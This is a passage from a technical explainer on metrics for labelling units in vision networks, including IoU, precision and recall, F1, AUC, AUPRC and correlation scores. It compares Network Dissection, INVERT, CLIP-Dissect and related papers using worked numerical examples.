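Even at the tight cutoff, a unit's best score can exceed the average chance score by luck, because Network Dissection tries 1,197 concepts on each unit and keeps the best. A score that is unlikely for any one concept is fairly likely for the best of that many. The size of this effect depends on how the active places are distributed. Activations and objects both come in patches, so when one patch lands on another, many places match at once. If the active places were scattered singly, a concept covering 0.1% of places would overlap with the unit at about 5 places by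 chance, and reaching the 231 needed for acceptance would be practically impossible.

In another invented case, 1,000,000 places are divided into patches of 100. The unit is active in 50 patches and the concept fills 10. An overlap of three patches is enough to pass, which has a chance of about 1 in 73,000. If the unit is tested against 1,197 concepts of this size, the chance that it passes with at least one is about 1 in 60, so a layer of 512 units would have about eight false detectors. With patches of 25 places, the same concept would pass only if ten patches overlapped, and there would be almost no false detectors.

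A patch of 100 places covers about half of a 14-by-14 map, and 1,000,000 places make up about 5,100 images, less than a tenth of Broden. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain many of the matches in the 2017 study. It is a more serious concern with a small probe set, especially if the labels fill whole images. The chest X-ray study at least tests its units against only 14 concepts, which leaves far fewer chances for a lucky match.

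A researcher could directly measure how high units score by chance by pairing each unit's activation maps with the wrong images and repeating the full search for the best concept. The shuffled maps would keep their patches of activation but lose any real connection to the labels. The researcher could then set the threshold at a score that only, say, 1% of shuffled units reach. The current threshold of 0.04 lacks a justification, and this test would provide one for it or for its replacement.

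### Rotating a layer at a fixed threshold

The rotation experiment, in which random blends of AlexNet's units gave 80% fewer unique detectors, controls for much of this. It thresholded each blended unit at its own top 0.5% of activations, compared it with the same 1,197 concepts, and required an IoU above 0.04 for a match. The range of possible concept sizes and the number of attempted matches were therefore the same before and after the rotation.

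Bau and colleagues also varied the rotation from slight to complete, and the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the complete rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, but the places network lost more, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to it having more detectors to begin with.

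Zhou and colleagues also checked that the rotated layer was still as useful to the network as the original. When they retrained the layers above it, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The 20% that remained is a rough upper limit on how many matches could be due to chance, if blended units are about as patchy as ordinary ones. The true number is probably smaller, because a blend can inherit a real preference from a unit that has a large weight in it.

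The direction of the result probably does not depend on the threshold of 0.04, because Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of five concepts before and after the rotation, and for most of the concepts the original unit had the higher IoU. The 80% figure is less certain, because a concept whose best unit falls from an IoU of 0.05 to 0.03 is no longer counted. The same experiment with a threshold of 0.02 or 0.10 might show a rather different drop.

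The result also doesn't hold for every network. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same threshold on three networks trained on ImageNet. The share of units that passed fell with rotation in an ordinary ResNet-50, stayed level in a ResNet-50 without the usual activation function at the layer's output, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there.

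Their explanation rests on the ReLU, the activation function that sets each unit's negative values to zero. They prove that the only changes to a layer that can pass through a ReLU and come out as an equivalent change are reordering the units and rescaling them by positive amounts, which rules out a general rotation. The ReLU therefore gives individual units a special status. Without it, a blend of units is as natural to study as a single unit.

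The modified ResNet-50 is the better evidence for this, since ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in other ways too. However, Godfrey and colleagues note that the two networks without the ReLU have far fewer units above the threshold even before rotation. When most units are already below 0.04, their scores could fall from 0.03 to 0.01 without changing the count. Comparing average scores would show whether rotation leaves the modified network unaffected.

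### Units, concepts and shares

Bau and colleagues usually count unique concepts, while Godfrey and colleagues and the chest X-ray study mainly count units. The two counts can be very different for the same layer. If 800 of a layer's 2,000 units pass the threshold and together match 200 different concepts, 40% of the units are detectors. Zhou and colleagues also report a percentage, but they divide the number of unique concepts by the number of units, which gives 10% for this layer.

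Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer can change which network ranks first. Zhou and colleagues find that ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG ranks first after the division. They prefer the undivided count as a measure of variety, although it may be biased towards large networks.

Dividing by the number of units has the opposite bias, toward smaller layers, because the list of concepts is finite. With 1,197 concepts, a layer of 2,048 units could not score above 58% even if every concept had its own detector, while a layer of 256 units could score 100%.

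Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but the layer had many more detector units and more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add many more unique concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify places. The measurement could also be part of the reason, since the 768-unit layer may already have detectors for most of the common concepts that can pass the threshold.

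Changing the threshold also affects the two counts differently. Up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane". As the threshold rises, the number of detector units drops each time one of these units falls below it, but "airplane" still counts as a unique detector until they all do. Whether a concept adds to the number of unique detectors depends only on its highest-scoring unit, and a wider layer has more units that might score highly. This is another reason to expect the ranking of networks to change with the threshold when their layers differ in width.

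Having many detector units for a concept doesn't mean that they match it well. For each object that ResNet-152 detects, Zhou and colleagues compared the number of detector units with the units' average IoU. The correlation was 0.08, which they describe as weak and positive but which is close to zero.

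## Overlap, precision and recall

A unit can match a concept badly by being active where the concept is absent or inactive where it is present. Both errors lower IoU, so IoU alone doesn't show which one a unit makes. Precision and recall measure them separately.

Precision is the share of a unit's active places that carry the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's places where the unit is active. With A active places, C places that carry the concept and x places that do both,

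precision = x / A

recall = x / C

For the lamp unit, precision is 3,000/5,000, or 0.60, and recall is 3,000/20,000, or 0.15. Most of the area where the unit is active shows a lamp, but the unit misses 85% of the lamp area.

A common way to combine the two is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall for the lamp unit is 0.24, while an ordinary average would be 0.375. The harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller number, so high precision can't make up for poor recall.

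### Two naming conventions

These definitions treat the unit as a detector, with its activation as the prediction and the label as the truth. NeuronEval, Oikarinen and colleagues' framework for comparing scores, instead treats an explanation such as "lamp" as a prediction of when the unit will be active. If the unit is active where there is no lamp, that is a false alarm under the first approach and a miss under the second. False alarms and misses therefore swap, and so do the names of several scores.

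| What the score measures | Name with the unit as detector | Name in NeuronEval | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active places that carry the concept | Precision | Recall | 0.60 |
| Share of the concept's places that are active | Recall | Precision | 0.15 |
| Average of two shares: concept places that are active, and other places that are inactive | Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.57 |
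| Average of two shares: active places with the concept, and inactive places without it | Inverse balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | 0.79 |
| Chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than an input without it | AUC | Inverse AUC | Needs the full activations |

IoU and F1 are the same under both conventions because they weight false positives and false negatives equally. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice of convention arbitrary and note that earlier papers chose differently. The 2015 study that found the lamp unit, for example, treated units as detectors.

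### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues show what goes wrong when a researcher relies on precision or recall alone. Their probe set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical "pets" unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. With the unit as the detector, four possible labels score as follows.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
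|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect precision because everything that activates the unit is an animal. Broadening a label can never lower its precision, and the label "anything" would have a precision of 1 for every unit. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect recall because the unit is active on every dog and every cat. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other labels. Oikarinen and colleagues based their tests with randomly removed and added labels on the same reasoning.

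One might try to repair precision by dividing it by the concept's frequency. Lamps cover 2% of places, so a precision of 0.60 is 30 times what chance would give. But if the probe set has n places,

(x/A) / (C/n) = (x/C) / (A/n).

The right-hand side is recall divided by the unit's active share. That share is the same for every label, so the repaired score ranks a unit's labels exactly as recall does, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all tie at 2.

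IoU still depends on the cutoff. If a stricter cutoff left the unit active only on the two dogs, "dog" would have an IoU of 1 and "pet" 0.67.

### F1 ranks labels as IoU does

Putting x/A and x/C into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2x / (A + C).

IoU is x / (A + C − x), and adding 1 to it gives (A + C) / (A + C − x). Dividing twice the IoU by that sum cancels the shared denominator:

2 IoU / (1 + IoU) = 2x / (A + C) = F1.

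F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so both metrics rank a unit's candidate labels in the same order and give the same best label.

Equivalent IoU and F1 thresholds have different values. Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077, and an IoU of 0.30 corresponds to an F1 of 0.46. A threshold from a paper that uses one score therefore has to be converted before it is used with the other.

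Average IoU and average F1 can rank layers differently. If one layer has two units with IoUs of 0.05 and 0.35, and another has two units at 0.19, the first layer has the higher average IoU (0.20 against 0.19) but the lower average F1 (0.31 against 0.32). Either score works for labelling a unit, but the choice can matter when comparing networks.

### What a low IoU can hide

IoU is related to precision and recall by

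1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

Swapping the values of precision and recall doesn't change IoU, so very different units can have the same score. Suppose a second unit is also active at 5,000 places, and 750 of them are among the 1,250 places its concept covers. Its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.15, so its IoU is 0.136, the same as the lamp unit's. The lamp unit is active mostly within its concept but covers little of it, while the second unit covers most of its concept but has 85% of its active places outside it.

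At a fixed cutoff, the size of the concept determines whether precision or recall is higher. Dividing their definitions gives precision/recall = C/A, where C is the size of the concept and A is the size of the active region, so precision is higher whenever the concept is larger than the active region. Readers can calculate precision and recall from the IoU if they know both sizes, but not if a paper reports only the label and its IoU.

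La Rosa and colleagues report that Network Dissection's labels for the last layer of ResNet-18 had an average IoU of 0.05, precision of 0.14 and recall of 0.15. So on average 86% of a unit's active area lay outside the concept it was labelled with. A unit with average precision and recall would have an IoU of 0.08. The lower figure of 0.05 suggests that many units did well on one of these two measures and badly on the other.

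They also counted images instead of pixels. In 58% of the images containing the labelled concept, the unit's active region overlapped the concept. But among the images where the unit was active at all, the active region overlapped the concept in only 14%. Most of the labels were scenes, which fill the picture, so any activity in a matching photograph counted as overlap. The units in this layer seem to have responded to their concepts fairly often, but also to many other things.

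More recent work sometimes reports precision and recall alongside IoU. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) does so for 512 units of ResNet-18, comparing labels based on human annotations with labels based on a segmentation network that recognises a fixed list of concepts. In the highest of five activation ranges, the labels based on human annotations had slightly higher IoU (0.070 against 0.065) and higher recall (0.137 against 0.109), but lower precision (0.183 against 0.213). Someone who mainly wanted to know what was present when a unit fired would prefer the segmentation-based labels for their higher precision, despite their lower IoU.

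### Are they object detectors?

A low recall matters if people take the word "detector" literally. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units to see whether the word was justified. Their main experiment used 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet and 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They counted whole images rather than locations within them, and used ImageNet's classes as the concepts.

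One unit had high precision but low recall for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. The 2015 study called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. The unit's average activation was also about 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other images. But the photographs included 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 contained only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

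Lowering the threshold finds more butterflies but lets in other images. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1,

where specificity is the share of images without the concept that stay below the threshold. The butterfly unit reached 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs. For every unit they studied, at least 96% of the images above this kind of threshold belonged to other classes.

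They call this a false-alarm rate, which is easy to misread. Usually the term means the share of images without the concept that pass the threshold, and this is also how their methods section defines it. The reported percentages are instead the share of passing images that lack the concept, or 1 minus precision. For a rare class the two can be far apart. Another Monarch unit had the highest informedness in the study, 0.91, which means that at most 9% of the other images can have passed its threshold. But only about one image in 580 was a Monarch, so 9% of the others would be about 65,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies. About 98% of the passing images would then be wrong. (The paper gives over 99% for this unit too, slightly more than its own counts seem to allow.)

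So the 99% figure partly reflects the choice of threshold. Informedness is balanced accuracy on a different scale, and neither depends on how rare a class is. The butterfly unit is a good detector by this measure, since its informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, higher than the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues reported for their airplane unit in VGG-16.

Recall is still low with a stricter threshold. Gale and colleagues also measured the percentage of a class's images that activated a unit more than any image from another class did. The highest in the network was 8%, for a unit with a precision of 0.97 on its 60 most activating images. Results were similar when 5% of the images above the threshold were allowed to come from other classes.

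They then looked at three units that had the highest IoU for "bus" in their networks according to Network Dissection.

| Unit | Trained on | Precision in the top 60 images | Average activation for buses | Average activation for other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, unit 494 | ImageNet | 0.00 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, unit 824 | Places | 0.27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, unit 320 | Places | 0.53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

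On average, all three units respond three to ten times as strongly to buses as to other images. But none reaches the 2015 standard of 0.75, and the top 60 images for one unit contain no buses.

Network Dissection's scores can still be correct, because it compares regions within images, whereas ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. A bus in the background of a street scene can therefore count as an error. An IoU just above 0.04 is also compatible with a precision below 0.10. The term "bus detector" is misleading if a reader takes it to mean a unit whose activation shows whether a photograph contains a bus.

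Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology, and suggest that a reasonable standard might be more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. That means recall and precision both above 0.5, which requires an IoU above 1/3. None of Bau and colleagues' selected examples scores that high, and the lamp unit cannot do so at the usual cutoff because of the ceiling on IoU. The standard is fair only if each unit's threshold can vary, as it did in the AlexNet experiment.

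### Parts and subtypes

A good reply to some of this evidence is that a unit may be a poor detector of its label but an excellent detector of something else. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects flying birds perfectly and responds to nothing else. With the label "bird", it has high precision and low recall, because it doesn't respond to birds on the ground. A unit that detects all cats perfectly but is labeled "black cat" has high recall and low precision, because it also responds to cats of other colors.

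The same can happen with parts. A unit that responds to rows of windows might be active on most buses, but also on trains and office blocks, so it would do badly if tested only as a bus detector. Gale and colleagues partly concede this when they write that some units respond to unknown features weakly correlated with an object class.

A researcher can test the reply by adding the narrower label. Suppose table lamps cover 4,000 of the 20,000 lamp places and account for all 3,000 of the lamp unit's hits. With the label "table lamp", precision stays at 0.60, but recall rises from 0.15 to 0.75 and IoU from 0.136 to 0.50. If recall had risen only slightly, a preference for table lamps would not explain the unit's low recall for "lamp".

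The narrower concept has to come from somewhere other than the images that activate the unit. Otherwise the reply can't be disproved, because a long enough description can fit any set of images. A proposed subtype is convincing only if it also predicts the unit's activity on new images. Until someone finds such a subtype for the butterfly unit, calling it a butterfly detector is still misleading, even if it detects some feature perfectly.

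### Counting images instead of pixels

Recall also depends on what counts as finding a concept. A unit that responds to the centre of every lamp has low recall over pixels, although it never misses a lamp. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* proposes a score that ignores how much of the concept the unit covers:

Detection Accuracy = images where the active region touches the concept / images that contain the concept.

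If 100 images contain lamps and the active region touches a lamp in 80 of them, the score is 0.80, whether the region covers each lamp completely or only a corner.

The 2021 paper proposed the score for comparing single concepts with Mu and Andreas's logical formulas. Longer formulas have an unfair advantage when IoU is both the search objective and the measure of success. The search keeps its best shorter formulas as it tries longer ones, so the best IoU never falls as formulas get longer. For one unit that responds to sports grounds, IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as the formula grew to ten concepts.

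The experiment compared Network Dissection's single-concept labels with formulas of up to three concepts, in the final layers of four networks trained on places.

| Network | Units where the formula has higher IoU | Units where the formula has higher Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.8% |

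The near-perfect results for IoU are not very informative, because the search guarantees them. Detection Accuracy gives a more even split, but it isn't neutral, because adding a concept with OR brings in new images, and the score falls if the unit finds the new concept less consistently than the old one. For a "pets" unit that found every dog and most cats, "dog" would score higher than "dog OR cat". Recall has the same weakness in the six-image example.

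The paper also argues for Detection Accuracy because it is more closely related to the network's accuracy than IoU is. For each unit in ResNet-18, the experiment measured the network's classification accuracy on images where the unit was active and its labelled concept was present. For units labelled with a single concept, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with Detection Accuracy and 0.04 with IoU. For units labelled with formulas, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.12.

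The paper takes this as evidence that Detection Accuracy reflects how concepts contribute to correct predictions. The experiment doesn't establish that, because a distinctive scene may be easy for a unit to detect and also easy for the network to classify. The difference between the correlations is still large enough to be interesting.

Detection Accuracy worked poorly for choosing labels. When the search picked the candidate with the highest Detection Accuracy at each step, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 ended up with a single concept, and the correlation with the network's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Detection Accuracy worked better as a stopping rule. When the search still chose formulas by IoU but stopped once Detection Accuracy no longer improved, the correlation rose to 0.53 and 245 units ended up with a single concept. Manual inspection found that for 179 of these units, the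 single concept summed up the longer formula from the ordinary search.

La Rosa and colleagues later used the name Detection Accuracy for a different metric, ordinary recall, which divides the number of overlapping pixels by the number of concept pixels. They call the image-level version Samples Coverage, and the two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same labels. In their ResNet-18 experiment, single-concept labels scored higher than formulas on Samples Coverage (0.58 against 0.53) but lower on Detection Accuracy (0.15 against 0.18).

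## AUC, correlation and other scores that keep the activation values

IoU, precision and recall are computed from a mask, which treats an activation barely above the cutoff the same as one ten times larger. If a unit reaches 40 on lamps and 4 on yellow walls, a cutoff of 3 turns both into a 1, and the mask no longer shows that the unit responds more strongly to lamps. Oikarinen and Weng cite this loss of information as a reason not to split activations into high and low. Oikarinen and colleagues add that it is hard to find one cutoff that works well for every unit.

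Several other scores use the activation values, or at least their order. Most of them don't need a cutoff, but they usually discard information about where in the image the unit was active.

### One number per image

Vision researchers usually apply these formulas to whole images, although they also work on individual pixels. To score whole images, researchers first reduce a unit's activation map to a single number, a step called pooling. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduces INVERT, a labelling method that averages the map by default. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) also uses the average.

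Suppose a small lamp in a photograph produces activations of 49 at two of a map's 196 positions and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.5. A photograph without a lamp that produces an activation of 1 everywhere has an average of 1, so it ranks higher. Using the maximum instead would rank the lamp photograph higher, because its maximum is 49 and the other's is 1. Bykov and colleagues use the maximum for networks that segment images.

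Neither choice keeps the location. A unit that responds to bedside tables could score well for "lamp" if the two usually appear in the same photographs, whereas its pixel-level IoU would be low because the active region misses the lamps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports a similar problem with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activity that a classifier learns from labelled images. A direction can classify images accurately without capturing the intended concept, so the paper adds scores based on segmentation. Its evidence is about trained directions, but single units can have the same problem because an image label doesn't mark where the concept is.

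Image labels take much less work to produce than pixel masks, and image-level scores also work for units that have no activation map, such as the outputs of a classifier.

### AUC

AUC compares every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it. It is the share of these pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more:

AUC = (pairs where the concept image has the higher activation) / (N₁ × N₀)

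N₁ is the number of images with the concept and N₀ the number without it. AUC is 1 if every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it, and 0.5 if the unit's activation is unrelated to the concept. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the share of images without the concept that pass the cutoff, as the cutoff moves from high to low.

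Bykov and colleagues' AUC formula, as printed, gives no credit for ties, while Oikarinen and colleagues count a tie as half a win. If a unit's activations are unrelated to the concept and are zero on 80% of images, 64% of pairs tie. Its AUC is then 0.18 without credit for ties and 0.5 with half credit. The sensible score for such a unit is 0.5.

AUC has several advantages. It needs no activation cutoff, so a unit's label can't depend on which cutoff a researcher chooses. Only the order of the activations matters, so squaring a unit's positive activations, for example, has no effect. AUC also doesn't depend on concept frequency. If a researcher added a copy of every photograph without a lamp, the number of pairs would double, but the share in which the lamp photograph has the higher activation would stay the same. A perfect unit scores 1 for any concept, common or rare, so AUC has no ceiling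 like the one on IoU.

Bykov and colleagues used this when they looked for units that respond to watermarks. INVERT had labelled one unit of a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". The researchers then added 50 images with Chinese text written over them and 50 with Latin text to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, although only 0.1% of the images contained Chinese text. If the top 0.5% of images had been counted as active, the IoU for "Chinese text" could not have exceeded about 0.2.

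The INVERT paper also compares the method with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT identified the right class for 73% to 87% of the 1,000 outputs, and Network Dissection did so for 19% or 20%. The methods were nearly equal on two segmentation networks. INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one, and both scored 95.2% on the other.

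The large gap on the classifiers is probably weaker evidence about AUC than it seems. A classifier's output has no spatial map, so Network Dissection presumably had to treat whole images as active and compare them with masks made from bounding boxes. The top 0.5% came to 100 images, but the probe set had only about 20 per class, so the active region could contain every image from several similar classes. IoU would then favour whichever class had the largest boxes.

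AUC can also be tested for significance because it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The test can detect some chance matches. For example, a deliberately poor label that Bykov and colleagues tried on one unit had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels for the same unit all had p-values below 0.005.

However, like Network Dissection, INVERT picks the highest-scoring of many concepts, here 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories. About 74 of them would pass the usual 5% significance level by chance. With 50 concept images among 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is significant for one concept, but correcting for 1,473 tests raises the threshold to about 0.67. Labels with an AUC above 0.9 easily pass both thresholds. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*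 (2025) treats this kind of search as learning in reverse and derives general limits on how far a label's score can differ on new data.

### A high AUC for a rare concept

Rare concepts are a bigger problem for AUC than luck is. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 images contain a concept, and each of them activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the images without it. The AUC is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But the remaining 1% of the images without the concept, 9,990 in total, all rank above the concept images. A cutoff low enough to catch every concept image therefore includes 10,990 images, so its precision is 1,000/10,990, or about 9%.

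A stricter cutoff at the top 0.5% would give even worse scores. None of those 5,000 images has the concept, so precision, recall and IoU would all be zero, and someone who looked at the unit's most activating images would not guess the label.

If half of the images contained the concept instead, the same AUC would mean that only 5,000 images without the concept ranked above those with it, and a cutoff that caught every concept image would have a precision of 99%. AUC can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

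For the same reason, AUC barely penalises a label that is too narrow. For example, a unit might respond equally to 20 dog breeds and to nothing else, in a probe set with 50 images of each of 1,000 classes. "Dog" would have an AUC of 1, and a single breed would have 0.99, because the other 950 dogs are less than 2% of the images that don't show that breed. IoU would be 1 for "dog" and 0.05 for the breed. If the unit missed 5% of the dogs, but none of that breed, the breed would have a higher AUC than "dog", at 0.991 against roughly 0.975.

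Bykov and colleagues found this tendency in four ImageNet networks, where the label with the highest AUC was usually a single class. They therefore let the researcher set a minimum concept frequency. For unit 88 of a ResNet-18, they show how the label changes:

| Minimum frequency | What the best label covers | Actual frequency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recreational vehicles, trailer trucks, garbage trucks | 0.3% | 0.96 |
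| 0.5% | Recreational vehicles and trucks, except pickups | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | A broader group of public transport and motor vehicles | 1.6% | 0.82 |

They describe this as a trade-off between simplicity and precision. INVERT doesn't need an activation cutoff, but it does need another setting that also affects the label.

### Area under the precision-recall curve

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, deals with rare concepts by averaging precision. The researcher goes through the images from the highest activation to the lowest and calculates precision P and recall R after each one:

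AUPRC = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

Recall rises only when a concept image appears in the ranking, so AUPRC is the average of the precision values at those points. In the example with 9,990 other images at the top, AUPRC is about 0.05 and AUC is 0.99. A high AUPRC requires the concept images to be near the very top.

The disadvantage of AUPRC is that its chance level equals the concept's frequency. An unrelated unit therefore scores 0.001 for the rare concept but 0.5 for one that appears in half of the images. This means that an AUPRC of 0.5 is far above chance for the rare concept but no better than chance for the common one.

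Oikarinen and colleagues call this version Inverse AUPRC. They use "AUPRC" for a score that splits the unit's activations into high and low and ranks the images by how strongly the concept is present. Their "AUC" also splits the activations, unlike the AUC in INVERT. When the concept labels are yes-or-no, they barely rank the images, so their AUPRC is close to precision times recall. For the lamp unit, which has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.15, it is about 0.09.

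### Mean difference and correlation

A simpler approach is to compare averages. If m₁ is the unit's mean activation on images with the concept, m₀ its mean on the others, and s₀ the standard deviation on the others, the mean activation difference is

MAD = (m₁ − m₀) / s₀

Subtracting m₀ is important because a unit may respond strongly to almost everything. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) makes this point about scores that use only the average activation on a label's images. Oikarinen and colleagues don't divide by s₀, so their score doubles if all of a unit's activations double, which makes it hard to compare across units.

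*SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates directions for steering image models, takes the divided version of MAD from *CoSy* (2024), a method that tests labels on generated images. *SwordBench* finds that MAD correlates highly with AUC and questions whether MAD is needed. The correlation is unsurprising because, if the activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, each MAD corresponds to one AUC. For example, a MAD of 3.29 corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. The two scores differ mainly when a few activations are extreme, because one huge value can pull up a mean but affects AUC only through the pairs that include it. Like AUC, MAD ignores concept frequency, so it has the same weakness with rare concepts.

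Pearson correlation doesn't ignore it. For activations aᵢ and labels cᵢ over n images, with means ā and c̄ and standard deviations σₐ and σ_c, it is

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ_c)

With yes-or-no labels and a concept frequency p, this simplifies to

r = (m₁ − m₀) / σₐ × √(p(1 − p))

Correlation is also a difference of means, but multiplied by an extra factor that shrinks as the concept becomes rarer. The factor is 0.5 when half of the images have the concept and about 0.03 when one in a thousand does. A unit can still reach a correlation of 1 for a rare concept, but only if it has one constant activation on all the concept images and another on all the rest. Adding a constant to the activations or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the correlation.

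Spearman correlation replaces activations and labels with their ranks before applying the same formula. Like AUC, it depends only on the order of the activations. If no two activations are tied and the probe set is large, it is approximately

√12 × (AUC − 0.5) × √(p(1 − p))

The score's maximum is very low for rare concepts because nearly all of the ranks belong to images without the concept, and the label does not rank those images against each other. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, even a unit that ranks every concept image first can reach only 0.055.

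The next table compares the scores for an invented unit whose activations follow bell curves of equal width, with a MAD of 3.29. Only the concept frequency changes. AUPRC is the version that ranks images by activation.

| Concept frequency | AUC | MAD | AUPRC | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

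When the concept's frequency is 0.1%, AUPRC is ten times as high in this example as in the earlier one, although AUC is the same. In a set of 1,000,000 images, half of the concept images now have at most about 500 images without the concept ranked above them, while in the earlier example every concept image had 9,990. AUC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all the concept images.

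Oikarinen and Weng brought Pearson scoring to vision from research on language models. In their 2024 paper, a SigLIP model (a network trained to match images with text) estimates the probability that each image shows the labelled concept. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations on images not used to choose the label. The estimates are graded, like the activations, so neither needs a cutoff. They use one SigLIP model to produce labels and another to score them, because a single model could make the same error about a concept in both steps and inflate the score.

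*Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports Pearson correlation alongside AUC. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept, so a few very strong activations can produce a high value even if the order of the rest is random. The paper's claim that a high value means activation rises monotonically with the presence of the concept is therefore too strong. Spearman correlation does measure monotonic agreement, but in Oikarinen and colleagues' survey of earlier work it appears only in studies of language models.

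### Cosine similarity and a constant shift

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the list of activations a and the list of labels c:

cosine = a·c / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

The double bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two masks, the score is the overlap divided by √(A × C). This equals the geometric mean of precision and recall. The lamp unit's mask scores 0.30.

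Correlation is cosine similarity after centring, which means subtracting each list's mean from its entries. The numerator becomes Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄), and the two lengths become √n σₐ and √n σ_c. The product of the lengths is n σₐ σ_c, which gives the formula for r. Centring changes little when both means are close to zero, and the correlation between the lamp unit's mask and the lamp labels is 0.29.

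The difference matters when a unit has a high average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on a concept bottleneck model that classified birds. Each unit in one of its layers learned one of 112 labelled concepts, such as a wing colour. They measured how well each score separated correct unit-label pairs from incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.01. They then added 1 to every activation and measured again.

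| Score | Original activations | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.8985 | 0.0443 |
| AUC (their Inverse AUC) | 0.8956 | 0.8956 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.8883 | 0.8883 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.7760 | 0.7760 |

None of the other scores they tested changed either. (The text of the paper gives a fall from 99.07% to 0.93% for cosine, which doesn't match its own table.)

The other scores had to stay the same, because adding a constant changes neither the order of the activations nor their distances from the mean. The experiment does show how much the shift damages cosine. The activations originally lay between 0 and 1, so after the shift every unit looked roughly constant. A constant unit has a cosine of √p with a concept of frequency p, which is 0.71 for a concept in half of the images and 0.22 for one in 5% of them. The most common concepts therefore score well for every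 unit.

Correlation ignores a unit's average activation, which is a good reason to prefer it to cosine similarity. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, that average doesn't matter in itself, because the biases of the next layer (constants that it adds to its inputs) can cancel any shift. Cosine similarity is also safe for units that are inactive on most images, where it is nearly the same as correlation.

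### Mutual information in CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect needs no human labels. It uses CLIP, an earlier image-and-text model of the same kind as SigLIP, to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. It then looks for the word whose pattern over the images best matches the unit's activations. The 2022 paper tries four ways of measuring the match, including plain cosine similarity and weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI:

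WPMI = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

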